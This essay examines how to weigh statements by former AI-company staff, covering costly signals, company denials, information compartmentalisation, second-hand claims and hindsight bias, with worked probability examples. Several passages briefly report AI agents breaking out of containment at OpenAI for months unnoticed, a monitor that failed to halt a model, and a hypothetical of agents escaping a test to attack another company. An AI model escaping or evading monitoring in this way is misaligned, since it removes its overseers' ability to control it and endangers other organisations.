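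Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecasting, and resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which would have permanently barred him from criticising OpenAI or mentioning that the agreement existed. According to AIWI, staff who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. News outlets valued Kokotajlo's equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million, and Time used the higher figure.

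On 11 May Kokotajlo wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself. On those figures, losing it would have left the family with at most about $300,000 to $350,000. The percentage is more informative than the sum, because a billionaire could give up $2 million without much thought.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a departing researcher sincerely distrusts the company. Perhaps 20% of sincere people would refuse to sign at that price, but only 1% of insincere people would. The likelihood ratio is 20, so a refusal should raise the reader's estimate to 95%. If refusing cost nothing, perhaps 60% of sincere people and 40% of insincere people would refuse. The ratio would be 1.5, and the estimate would rise only to 60%.

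On the first set of numbers, 80% of sincere people and 99% of insincere people would sign. A signature should therefore lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the signer is sincere only from 50% to about 45%. Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, but his colleagues' signatures are very weak evidence of what they believed.

Kokotajlo did not lose the equity in the end. On 17 May Vox published an investigation into the exit agreements, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. Altman said the next day that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI gave former employees the same assurance in an internal memo, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he had kept his. He therefore did not pay $2 million for the right to speak, but his refusal to sign is still evidence of sincerity because of what he expected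 to lose when he made the decision. In a comment on 11 May he referred to the equity "I gave up", so he seems to have considered it gone.

The refusal also brought Kokotajlo rewards, which might weaken the signal. A LessWrong user, simeon_c, proposed that AI safety funders give Kokotajlo money or "social reward". Another commenter argued that anyone who had signed such an agreement should probably be ineligible for leadership positions in AI safety. simeon_c later wrote that the 85% figure had made Kokotajlo "a bit of a heroic figure on Twitter". Kokotajlo now heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor.

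Rewards weaken a costly signal only if the speaker expected them. Kokotajlo had already refused when the forum discussed paying him, and he wrote that he was "a bit scared of media attention" and didn't yet know what he wanted to say. He might have guessed that people in AI safety would admire the refusal, but admiration was a very uncertain reward in exchange for most of his family's wealth. His position at the nonprofit matters more for what he says today, since its donors might lose interest if he decided that AI was safe.

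simeon_c suggested compensating people who refuse to sign. More people could then afford to speak, but each refusal would be weaker evidence of sincerity, because insincere people could also count on getting their money back.

### Sincere people can be wrong

Kokotajlo's willingness to lose the money is evidence that he believed what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right. In the earlier example of the skipped test, the reader had a 5% chance of hearing the allegation if it was false. Suppose three of those percentage points come from honest misunderstanding and two from spite. If the speaker has given up so much that spite is no longer plausible, the likelihood ratio rises from 6 to 10, and the reader's estimate that the allegation is true rises from 60% to 71%. A larger sacrifice can't raise it further, because sacrifice doesn't prevent misunderstandings. If the whole 5% came from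 misunderstanding, the estimate would stay at 60%.

One of Kokotajlo's claims shows that a speaker's sincerity does little to establish whether an account is accurate. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a board to review new models before release. Kokotajlo said in The New York Times that he had been told that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the tests had used no OpenAI models.

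Kokotajlo was repeating what someone else had told him, so even if he was completely honest, his sacrifice couldn't show whether Microsoft's denial was true. Microsoft later reversed the denial, telling The New York Times that some small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Kokotajlo was largely right, but readers learned this only from Microsoft's second answer.

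### Why the number of complaints can mislead

OpenAI's exit agreements also affected how many critics the public heard. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed this kind of problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). Their model has three participants, for example a regulator, a manager who may be breaking the rules, and an employee who knows whether the manager is.

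The employee can complain to the regulator but can't prove anything. Some employees may have reasons to complain falsely, and the regulator can't tell which. The manager sees whether the regulator investigates, but not whether the employee complained, and can threaten in advance to punish the employee if there is an investigation. The regulator chooses how likely it is to investigate with and without a complaint.

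A regulator that investigates every complaint and nothing else helps the manager, who can threaten to end an employee's career if an investigation ever begins. The employee can then stay completely safe by keeping silent, so a frightening enough threat will stop all complaints. The manager never has to carry out the threat, and so loses nothing by making it. The regulator receives no complaints and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

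If the regulator instead investigates 60% of the time after a complaint and 20% without one, complaining raises the employee's risk of punishment by 40 percentage points instead of 100. The manager would also have to punish silent employees a fifth of the time to keep the threat credible, which is a serious drawback if good staff are hard to replace. Chassang and Padró i Miquel concluded that a regulator who wants to hear from witnesses cannot respond fully to what they say. Richter and Kusner trace the idea to randomised response, a survey technique that uses chance to hide individual answers.

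The number of complaints can even rise while misconduct falls. If 40 teams break a rule, each team has one witness, and 5% of the witnesses complain, the regulator gets two complaints. If a new law then halves the number of offending teams but leads half of the witnesses to complain, the regulator gets ten.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggested first encouraging complaints, by making investigations reveal little about who complained, and only then increasing enforcement. The regulator might start by investigating 15% of the time after a complaint and 5% of the time without one, then gradually raise those rates to 60% and 20%. An investigation remains three times as likely after a complaint, so it reveals no more to the manager about whether someone complained as enforcement increases. If complaints then fall, it is probably because misconduct has fallen.

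Public criticism of OpenAI before May 2024 was a poor measure of how its former staff felt. More than 500 people may have signed exit agreements that restricted criticism of the company, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites. The agreements also forbade signatories to mention them, so outsiders could not know that former staff might have a contractual reason to stay silent. OpenAI withdrew its threat to former staff's vested equity in May, and 13 people signed the Right to Warn letter in early June, 11 of them current or former OpenAI staff.

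More people criticised OpenAI that spring, perhaps because the company had suddenly become much worse. The New York Times reported that the resignations of Leike and of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had galvanised others to speak. But speaking out had also just become much less risky, and a monthly count of critics can't separate the two effects.

### The company's own interest

The people who reply for a company usually have interests too, often much larger than the critic's. At a market value of $1 trillion, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost its shareholders $10 billion, or about 5,000 times what Kokotajlo put at risk. Executives own many of those shares, and a company that is about to go public has a particular reason to avoid bad news. The company's reply may still be true, so a reader should ask how much more likely the company would be to give it if the critic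 were wrong than if the critic were right.

A company is usually hardly more likely to issue a bare denial when an allegation is false than when it is true. Suppose a reader, after hearing from a former employee, thinks there is a 60% chance that the company skipped the test. If a company that ran the test would deny the allegation 99% of the time, and one that skipped it might do so 90% of the time, a denial should lower the reader's estimate only to about 58%. A dated test log that outsiders can check should lower it much further. If 40% of companies that ran the test would publish such a log, but only 2% of those that skipped it could produce a convincing one, the estimate would drop from 60% to 7%.

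Vague replies are even weaker evidence than denials. According to Chan, OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The phrase doesn't describe any act, so no document could contradict it.

A reply can also be accurate but misleading. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the provision on vested equity and that he hadn't known about it. The first statement could be true because the threat worked. OpenAI would have had no need to take equity from people who signed, and AIWI quotes Mowshowitz as writing that everyone did until Kokotajlo.

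The second statement is harder to accept. Business Insider reported that Vox soon published an April 2023 document with Altman's signature, and AIWI says Vox's reporting showed that senior leaders had approved the provisions. Chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that Altman knew. It is still better evidence than his denial, because he had a strong reason to say he hadn't known, whether or not it was true, and the document dates from a year before anyone outside was asking.

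Lawsuits give speakers another reason to slant their accounts, but they can also make documents public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued OpenAI in 2024 and accused it of putting profit before its original mission. OpenAI responded publicly that Musk had cherry-picked from the private journal of Greg Brockman, another co-founder, and had agreed in 2017 to a for-profit structure. Both sides wanted to win, so neither's account of the journal was neutral, but without the lawsuit the public would probably never have seen any of it. In May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't show whose version was right.

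Lobbying can show what a company will accept when its promises become binding. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Bores cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

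Bores has sponsored AI legislation, which gives him a political interest in this argument. OpenAI might have objected to the details of a bill rather than to audits in general. Even so, a voluntary policy is a weaker signal than support for a binding law, because the company can drop the policy when it becomes inconvenient.

Statements to investors can be more credible than posts on X, because a company that misleads investors about something important risks lawsuits and penalties. That risk adds the most credibility to specific factual claims. Nolan reported that Anthropic's prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of unusual candour, since companies going public have legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong. A statement in a prospectus that the company had completed every promised test before each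 launch would be much stronger evidence, because the company would face a serious legal risk if it were false.

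## What one employee was in a position to see

An honest former employee with no grievance and nothing to gain can still mislead people, because they saw only part of the company. This is true of any large employer, but AI developers also restrict information to the staff who need it, so colleagues often don't know about each other's work.

### How developers restrict information

In July 2025 the Financial Times described a system at OpenAI called "information tenting". Staff working on the model that became o1 had to check that a colleague was also in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. One person told the newspaper that people at first had access to everything or nothing, and that OpenAI later learned to share some things with staff but not others. The company also kept some of its technology on offline computers and required fingerprint scans to enter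 certain rooms.

OpenAI had sensible reasons for this secrecy. Rivals and foreign governments would like to copy its methods, and anyone who stole a dangerous model could strip out its safeguards. The secrecy is therefore poor evidence that a company is hiding something shameful, but it means that two honest colleagues can give opposite answers when asked whether the company tested a model properly.

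Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in mid-2025 after about a year, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and that the company's internal chat had several workspaces with different permissions.

Training methods are among the most closely guarded secrets, because a rival may be able to use a good idea after hearing it described in one sentence. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly after a suspected leak of such details. The secrecy also affects testers, who may receive a finished model without knowing what went into its training. They then can't tell whether a good score reflects safer behaviour or practice on very similar questions.

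Divisions between teams can keep as much from an employee as formal secrecy does. Until mid-2026, OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI disbanded the team days after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that the work passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but "no single team now holds the whole picture". In early August OpenAI slowed its next model because of its hacking ability, yet a biologist there could honestly have said that month that every test they knew of had gone well.

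The dates of a person's employment also matter, because companies reorganise often. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In July the team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, resigned, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left within days. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI put Heidecke's teams under its head of alignment and appointed an interim head of safety systems. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* described an earlier change of leader on the Preparedness team. Someone who left OpenAI in January 2026 would therefore describe who approved safety work there differently from someone who left in September, even if both were accurate.

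Only a few people make the most important decisions, and even some of those with formal authority may hear about them late. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI until November 2023, said that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If directors can learn of a launch that way, an ordinary engineer could easily miss the discussion that came before it.

### What different roles could witness

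The table lists what people in six roles would probably see firsthand. This varies by company, and a person may have learned more from colleagues than their job title suggests.

| Role | Test results | Time allowed for testing | Launch decisions | Board discussions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher, who builds the basic model | Scores for ability, seldom for safety | Only the launch date | Hears the outcome | No | Hears the official version |
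| Safety evaluator | Sees their own tests | Yes | May give advice | No | Hears them from managers |
| Policy or report writer | Reads summaries from many teams | Sees when results arrive | Sees drafts and approvals | Rarely | Sees the wording that managers choose |
| Security engineer | Sees some hacking tests, and access logs | Little | Hears the outcome, unless security is in dispute | No | Only for security decisions |
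| Executive | Reads summaries | Can set it | Yes | When invited | Knows their own, hears colleagues' |
| Board member | Sees what executives present | Only by asking | Sometimes approves them | Yes | Knows their own, hears executives' |

Serious allegations often combine facts known to different groups of staff. AIWI reported an anonymous case from April 2025 in which insiders said that OpenAI had safety-tested earlier versions of its models instead of the versions it released. An evaluator would know the test score and how many days they had for testing, but might not know that colleagues had changed the model afterwards. A researcher who worked on the final version would know about the changes, but perhaps not which version the evaluators had received. They might notice the problem only by comparing what they knew.

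The same difficulty arises if an evaluator says that executives launched a model knowing it had failed a test. The launch is public and the evaluator saw the failure, but may only be assuming that the executives were told. A reader who is 95% sure that the model failed, and 70% sure that the executives heard about it if it did, can be only about 67% sure of the whole allegation. An email sending the result to the executives would remove most of the doubt about whether they knew.

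A company's reasons for its decisions are the hardest thing for ordinary staff to observe. In October 2026 Dario Amodei replied to a critic with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made its models safer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the list. One decision was to put strong biological safeguards on its models. Amodei said the company did this because of worrying results in trials of how much the models could help with dangerous biology, and because it had caught people who might have been trying to misuse them. A biology evaluator could confirm the trial results, and a member of the team that looks for misuse could confirm that such people had been caught, but neither could confirm that these were the reasons Anthropic acted.

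Amodei could, but he also has one of the largest stakes in how people judge the decision. Mowshowitz suspected that in several cases on the list, other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, had forced Anthropic to act as it did. Claims about why a company did something are generally hard to check, because the few people who know usually have a lot to lose by giving an embarrassing answer, and most of the people who would readily give one are guessing.

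### Second-hand knowledge at the top of OpenAI

A senior position doesn't guarantee first-hand knowledge. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, then reinstated him five days later. Few people at any AI company have been better placed to observe it than Ilya Sutskever, who was both chief scientist and a director. He had written a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

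In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in the memo had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He said he had believed what Murati told him, and realised only in hindsight that he had known it "through secondhand knowledge". He now thought such knowledge could be useful as "an invitation for further investigation".

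Some of the memo's claims were much easier to check than others. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, a startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had not worked there either, and he had not checked it with the people involved. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, said publicly in 2024 that the firm had only asked Altman to choose between it and OpenAI. Graham had a friendship with Altman to protect, but he was much closer to the event than Murati or Sutskever.

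Another item concerned a commitment to have OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board review new models. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told Murati OpenAI's legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo could skip this review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had told Altman no such thing. Sutskever had witnessed none of this, but if the memo contained the messages, a director could read them without relying on his judgement or Murati's. The director would still have needed to ask what else was said, because Murati had chosen which screenshots to send.

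The directors also had to avoid counting one witness twice. Murati spoke to them herself, so where Sutskever's memo repeated her claims, it added almost nothing to what they could learn from her directly. His account of his own disagreements with Altman was separate evidence. A memo that mixes the two without marking them makes it look as if two people had seen everything in it.

Accounts by people who have already left also include second-hand knowledge. In August 2024, four months after he left OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of its staff working on the long-term risks of AI had gone. He could count his own team while he worked there, but for later departures he had to rely on friends or public announcements. Those sources are good enough for a headcount but much worse for learning what managers thought about the departures. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had no access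 to what went on behind the scenes, although he described how the changes had felt.

When a departing insider repeats a second-hand claim, a reader can ask what job the original speaker had, when they said it, and whether they saw the event or heard about it from someone else. If the insider can't answer, the claim is close to a rumour, even if the insider is honest.

### Facebook's reply to Frances Haugen

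Companies often answer a critic by pointing out how little the critic could see. On 5 October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, testified about the company to a US Senate subcommittee. Facebook replied the same day that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had managed no one, and had "never attended a decision-point meeting with C-level executives". It added that she had said more than six times in her testimony that she had not worked on the subject in question.

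This would have been a strong answer to someone relying on memory, but Haugen had copied thousands of pages of internal documents. Her best-known claim was that Facebook's researchers had found Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Haugen had not worked on that research, but anyone could read the researchers' slides, so the evidence did not depend on which meetings she had attended.

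Facebook's reply to the claim about teenagers was much better because, persuasive or not, it addressed what the documents showed. In September 2021 it argued that some of the research used small samples. It also argued that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

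The remark about meetings was relevant to Haugen's claims about motive. She told the senators that Facebook's leaders knew how to make its products safer and had put profits first. Someone who has never attended executives' meetings can't observe how they weighed safety against profit. But Haugen had some documents on this too, including notes from briefings with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. She said they showed that he had chosen to protect a measure of how much users interacted rather than make changes that would have reduced misinformation. Such notes could establish what staff proposed and what he decided. They would be weaker evidence of his reasons, since the note-taker may have simplified them or left some out.

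Haugen had already volunteered the limits that Facebook pointed out. Her admissions that she had not worked on a subject arguably made her more credible, because a witness who says what they don't know gives the audience some reason to trust the rest of their account.

An employee at an AI company today would find it harder to do what Haugen did. Facebook's internal message boards were unusually open, so a product manager could read other teams' research. The New York Times reported that the company made some of those discussion groups private within about a week of Haugen's testimony. At a company that compartmentalizes projects into "tents", a worried employee may be able to show documents only from their own project, so a critic's lack of documents is weaker evidence against them.

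### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson had one of the widest views of any departing insider so far. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as a conduit between the teams that built the models and the interested public, and notes that he was neither a programmer nor a data scientist.

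Someone who writes launch reports has to collect results from many teams, and so sees some information that is otherwise kept within those teams. Robinson could probably see which results arrived late, what reviewers asked him to change, and how the pace of work differed between an early launch and a recent one. He also knew exactly what OpenAI had promised, because he had led the writing of the framework. An evaluator would know far more about a single test but might not know what happened to the other results.

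Robinson's job also limited what he could see. He would usually have read a summary of a test instead of running it, so he could have missed the testers' errors or omissions. His reports covered models at launch, so he was poorly placed to observe them during training. He would not normally have attended board meetings, and his role gave him no special knowledge of why executives chose the launch dates they did. He joined in 2023, after ChatGPT launched, so he had to rely on colleagues for knowledge of OpenAI's earliest years.

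These limits affect some claims in his Atlantic essay more than others. The best-supported claim is about his own working life. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. He could observe this directly during his three and a half years at OpenAI. It is evidence about the people he worked with, but much less so about others, such as the engineers who secure the company's computers.

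Robinson also wrote that he "never encountered a colleague" with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. Because he is reporting an absence, the strength of this evidence depends on how many colleagues he knew. OpenAI had roughly 10,000 staff on LinkedIn in July 2026. Suppose he knew the backgrounds of 300 of them, or 3%. If ten people with such experience were scattered at random through the company, there would be a 74% chance that he knew none of them. With 50 such people, the chance would drop to 22%.

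If OpenAI were using what such people knew, they would not be scattered at random across the company. A former nuclear safety engineer whose job was to make launches safer would very probably have met the person who wrote the launch reports. Robinson's remark is therefore good evidence that such experience had little influence on launches, but only weak evidence that nobody at OpenAI had it.

He was partly in a position to judge his claim that the industry's measures of how well models match human values are "coarse". He worked with the results of such measures for years and knew what conclusions the reports could support. But judging whether better measures exist takes technical expertise, so it also helps to ask the researchers who design them.

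The most alarming parts of the essay come from incidents that did not depend on his job. Robinson cited the Hugging Face attack and a later failure during a training run. According to 华尔街见闻's paraphrase, a monitoring system raised an alarm in the later case but did not shut the model down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. His job may have helped him understand these events, but the evidence for them is in OpenAI's records, so his word adds little. His argument that trial and error is bound to produce failures is reasoning rather than observation, and readers can assess it themselves.

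Robinson compares AI companies with nuclear power plants and airports. Constantin quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." Robinson could judge the first half of that sentence from inside OpenAI, but on the second half he has no particular advantage over anyone who has read about nuclear safety. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, pointed out that aviation learned its lessons through great losses and over more time than AI has. If Barak is right, borrowing the methods of other industries may be harder than Robinson's comparison suggests, though that hardly justifies rushing AI development.

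Employees can also absorb a company's way of thinking. Josh Marshall, who wrote the Talking Points Memo article, thought he detected this in how Robinson discussed "intelligence" and "rogue behavior" in an interview. Marshall still found him useful because Robinson had joined sceptical of both AI hype and predictions of doom, but had come to think he could not rule out a catastrophe.

Joshua Achiam, who spent almost nine years at OpenAI, agreed with Robinson's central criticism. According to 华尔街见闻, he wrote that safety practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Achiam had done a different job, so his agreement adds more than a teammate's would. But he had left in July, and both of them could read about the same incidents in the news. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence of what they each saw before the summer than of how OpenAI behaved afterwards.

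In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That week, it had cancelled the launch of a version of Astra after the model failed safety tests. The News International reports that OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models. These are counterexamples to the idea that nothing could delay a launch, but they are compatible with Robinson's description of his own work, since a company can cancel one launch and still leave its staff too little time to prepare for the others.

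Robinson does not appear to have accused OpenAI of releasing a model without a test its framework required. That is some evidence that OpenAI did not do this, because he would have been unusually likely to know if it had.

### "I saw nothing wrong"

Current and former staff sometimes defend a company by saying they never saw it do anything wrong. Their word is more reassuring if they were likely to have seen any wrongdoing that occurred.

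Suppose a reader gives even odds that a company has some bad practice, such as cutting tests short, and that only 10% of staff are in a position to notice it. A randomly chosen honest employee has a 90% chance of saying "I saw nothing wrong" if the practice exists, and a 100% chance if it doesn't. Hearing this should therefore lower the reader's estimate from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 47%.

Ten such statements from people in separate teams are stronger evidence than one. If each person independently had a 10% chance of being able to see the practice, the chance that all ten missed it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the reader's estimate should drop to 26%. But if all ten work in one team with the same access, either all of them could have seen it or none could. The chance that they all missed it is then still 90%, and the estimate stays at 47%.

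In reality, members of a team with access might sometimes miss the practice. If each had an 80% chance of noticing it, one person's statement would lower the estimate to 48%, and ten would lower it to 47%. When a company publishes reassuring quotes from ten members of its product team, outsiders learn barely more than they would from one.

These figures also assume that everyone who saw the practice would admit it. If half would keep quiet or deny it, one statement would lower the estimate only to 49%, and ten from separate teams would lower it to 37%. Staff who still work for the company, or who own its shares, may well be that reluctant.

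One well-placed person's account can change the estimate more than all ten of the others. Suppose an evaluator ran the tests in question and would have had an 80% chance of noticing and reporting that someone had cut them short. If that evaluator says the tests ran in full, the estimated chance that they were cut short should fall from 50% to 17%. Robinson is an intermediate case. If OpenAI had launched a model in breach of its framework, perhaps there is a 70% chance that he would have known and, if he did, a 50% chance that he would have mentioned it in his essay. Because he didn't mention it, a 50% estimate that such a launch happened should fall to 39%. A reader who thinks confidentiality would have stopped him should lower the estimate less.

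French-Owen's account of OpenAI is partly reassuring. He wrote that safety was more of a priority there than readers of critical blogs might guess, and that many people worked on it. AIWI lists an anonymous claim from April 2025, when he still worked there, that OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations from months to days. Both accounts could be true. His is good evidence that many people worked on safety, but he helped build Codex, a coding tool, and someone in that job would not necessarily know how many days the evaluators had.

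The same arithmetic weakens some accusations. A former employee may say, "I never saw anyone run the test they promised." If the company did run it and only 10% of staff would have seen it, 90% of them could honestly say the same. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the company skipped the test should raise that estimate only to 53%. Ten such statements from people on separate teams would raise it to 74%, while ten from one team with the same access would leave it at 53%. But a single person who says, "I was in the meeting where we cancelled the test," can provide strong evidence, however few of their colleagues could have seen it.

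Occasionally almost nobody can see a problem. The agents' breakout at OpenAI ran for months before anyone caught it, The Next Web reported. During that time, nearly everyone at the company could have honestly said they had seen no sign of a breakout, but even hundreds of such statements would have been very weak evidence that none had happened. The two employees who reportedly warned that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models gave more useful information, because they had noticed that the company might not be able to tell if there was a breakout.

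## Hindsight and changing memories

An honest, well-placed former employee can also give a wrong account because their memory has changed. People often speak out months or years later, when they know how things turned out. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined the results of earlier studies and concluded that the main cause may be how people think rather than what they want. If so, a reader can't detect the bias by looking into the speaker's grievances and shareholdings.

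### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids, where the older British commanders struggled.

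The students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups were also told in a final sentence that one of the outcomes had really happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. Fischhoff asked everyone to base their estimates on the passage.

| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told this outcome had happened |
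|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who thought an outcome had happened judged it more likely than other students did. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and these students' estimates were higher in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

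He also expressed the effect as a likelihood ratio. On average, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds the students gave it. At that ratio, an employee who thought there was a 10% chance of a security breach would look back after a breach and put the chance at about 18%. Even the highest ratio he found, 3.5, would raise it only to 28%. A former employee who says "I knew this would happen" therefore probably either was quite worried beforehand or is exaggerating for some other reason. But the students had no stake in the Gurkha war, and the effect may be larger for people who lived through the events.

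In the second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as if they hadn't. They still rated it 9.2 points higher on average than people who didn't know it. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of people who hadn't known the outcome. Those who had learned it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't. Asking a former employee to set aside what happened later is therefore unlikely to help much.

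An earlier study by Fischhoff and Beyth is closer to the situation of departing staff, because its participants had made real predictions. Just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, they estimated the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. The researchers could detect these errors only because they had kept the original answers.

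Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows an outcome would give it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it would. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham had found an effect of similar size and called it small. They estimated that it would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task and what people learned about the outcome.

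Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. One, with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two failed to replicate the original finding. The bias is well supported overall, but it may not affect every witness.

### Memory, inevitability and blame

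Knowing how things turned out can distort an account in at least three ways, and each needs a different check. Suppose an engineer thought in March that there was a 10% chance of AI agents escaping from a test, and in July some escaped.

The engineer may misremember, and say they had thought an escape was likely. A message from March could correct this.

Or the engineer may remember the 10% accurately but now think the escape was bound to happen because the monitoring was so thin. Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism". The old message wouldn't help, since the engineer already remembers their earlier view correctly. Finding out how many earlier tests had equally thin monitoring and no escape would be more useful.

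The engineer may also judge the decision to run the test by its result, calling the managers reckless for something that would have seemed reasonable if the agents had stayed put. A reader can ask whether the engineer would have condemned the decision in June. The engineer could well have done so, because a 10% chance of agents attacking another company may be too high to accept. In that case, the decision was bad whatever happened next.

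People also learn from outcomes, which isn't a bias. An escape is evidence that the safeguards were weaker than staff had thought. In *Hindsight bias*, a later retrospective on this research, Fischhoff distinguishes the bias from what people can genuinely learn from knowing what happened. A former employee who says "I now think the risk was higher than I realised" may have learned something from the outcome. One who says "I knew at the time" is making a claim about their past beliefs, which a document could contradict.

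### What people say on the way out

Fischhoff thought hindsight bias arises because people make sense of a new fact by immediately fitting it together with everything else they know. A resignation is one such fact, and people who quit have to explain it to their friends, their next employer and themselves. They may come to remember a meeting that was merely irritating at the time as the moment they knew they had to leave, and they may forget the months when their objections got a fair hearing.

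The reasons people give also depend on who is asking. Many employers hold an exit interview, a conversation in someone's last days about why they are leaving. *Now That I'm Gone, Let Me Tell You How I Feel* (Fynes, 2018) cites a 1975 study by Hinrichs in which over 40% of former employees changed their reason when an outsider interviewed them after the company had. *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews* (Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon, 1988) reports that an earlier Hinrichs study found no significant correlation, over three years, between the reasons managers heard in exit interviews and those given in questionnaires mailed afterwards.

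People generally gave more polite answers in exit interviews than they did later. *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints* (König, Richter and Isak) describes a 1969 study in which leavers appeared to withhold their opinions and give socially acceptable reasons. Their answers to a later questionnaire agreed only weakly with what they had said in the interview. *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview* (Giacalone, 1988) lists possible motives for this, including fear of retribution, a wish to leave on good terms and worry about hurting colleagues. Workforce's *Weighing the Truth of Exit Interviews* quotes a researcher who said that many women told their employers they were leaving to spend more time with their families, but were working somewhere else a year later. Some of them may have changed their plans.

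Senior staff may be especially guarded. Giacalone and colleagues asked 99 employees to rate, from 1 to 5, how freely they would discuss various topics in an exit interview. On the topic of upper management, managers who were unhappy with it averaged 3.25, against 4.50 for managers who were happy with it. Among other staff, the happy and unhappy groups barely differed. The study measured intentions, not behavior in actual interviews, but the results suggest that a senior employee's warm farewell is a poor guide to what they thought of upper management.

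Choosing between an early account and a late one is hard because people become freer to speak over time but remember less accurately. If a researcher thanks everyone on the way out and attacks the company six months later, the company may quote the farewell as proof that the attack is insincere. Suppose 60% of leavers with a serious complaint would write a friendly farewell, compared with 90% of those without one. A reader who put the chance that this researcher had a serious complaint when they left at 50% should lower that estimate only to 40% after reading the farewell.

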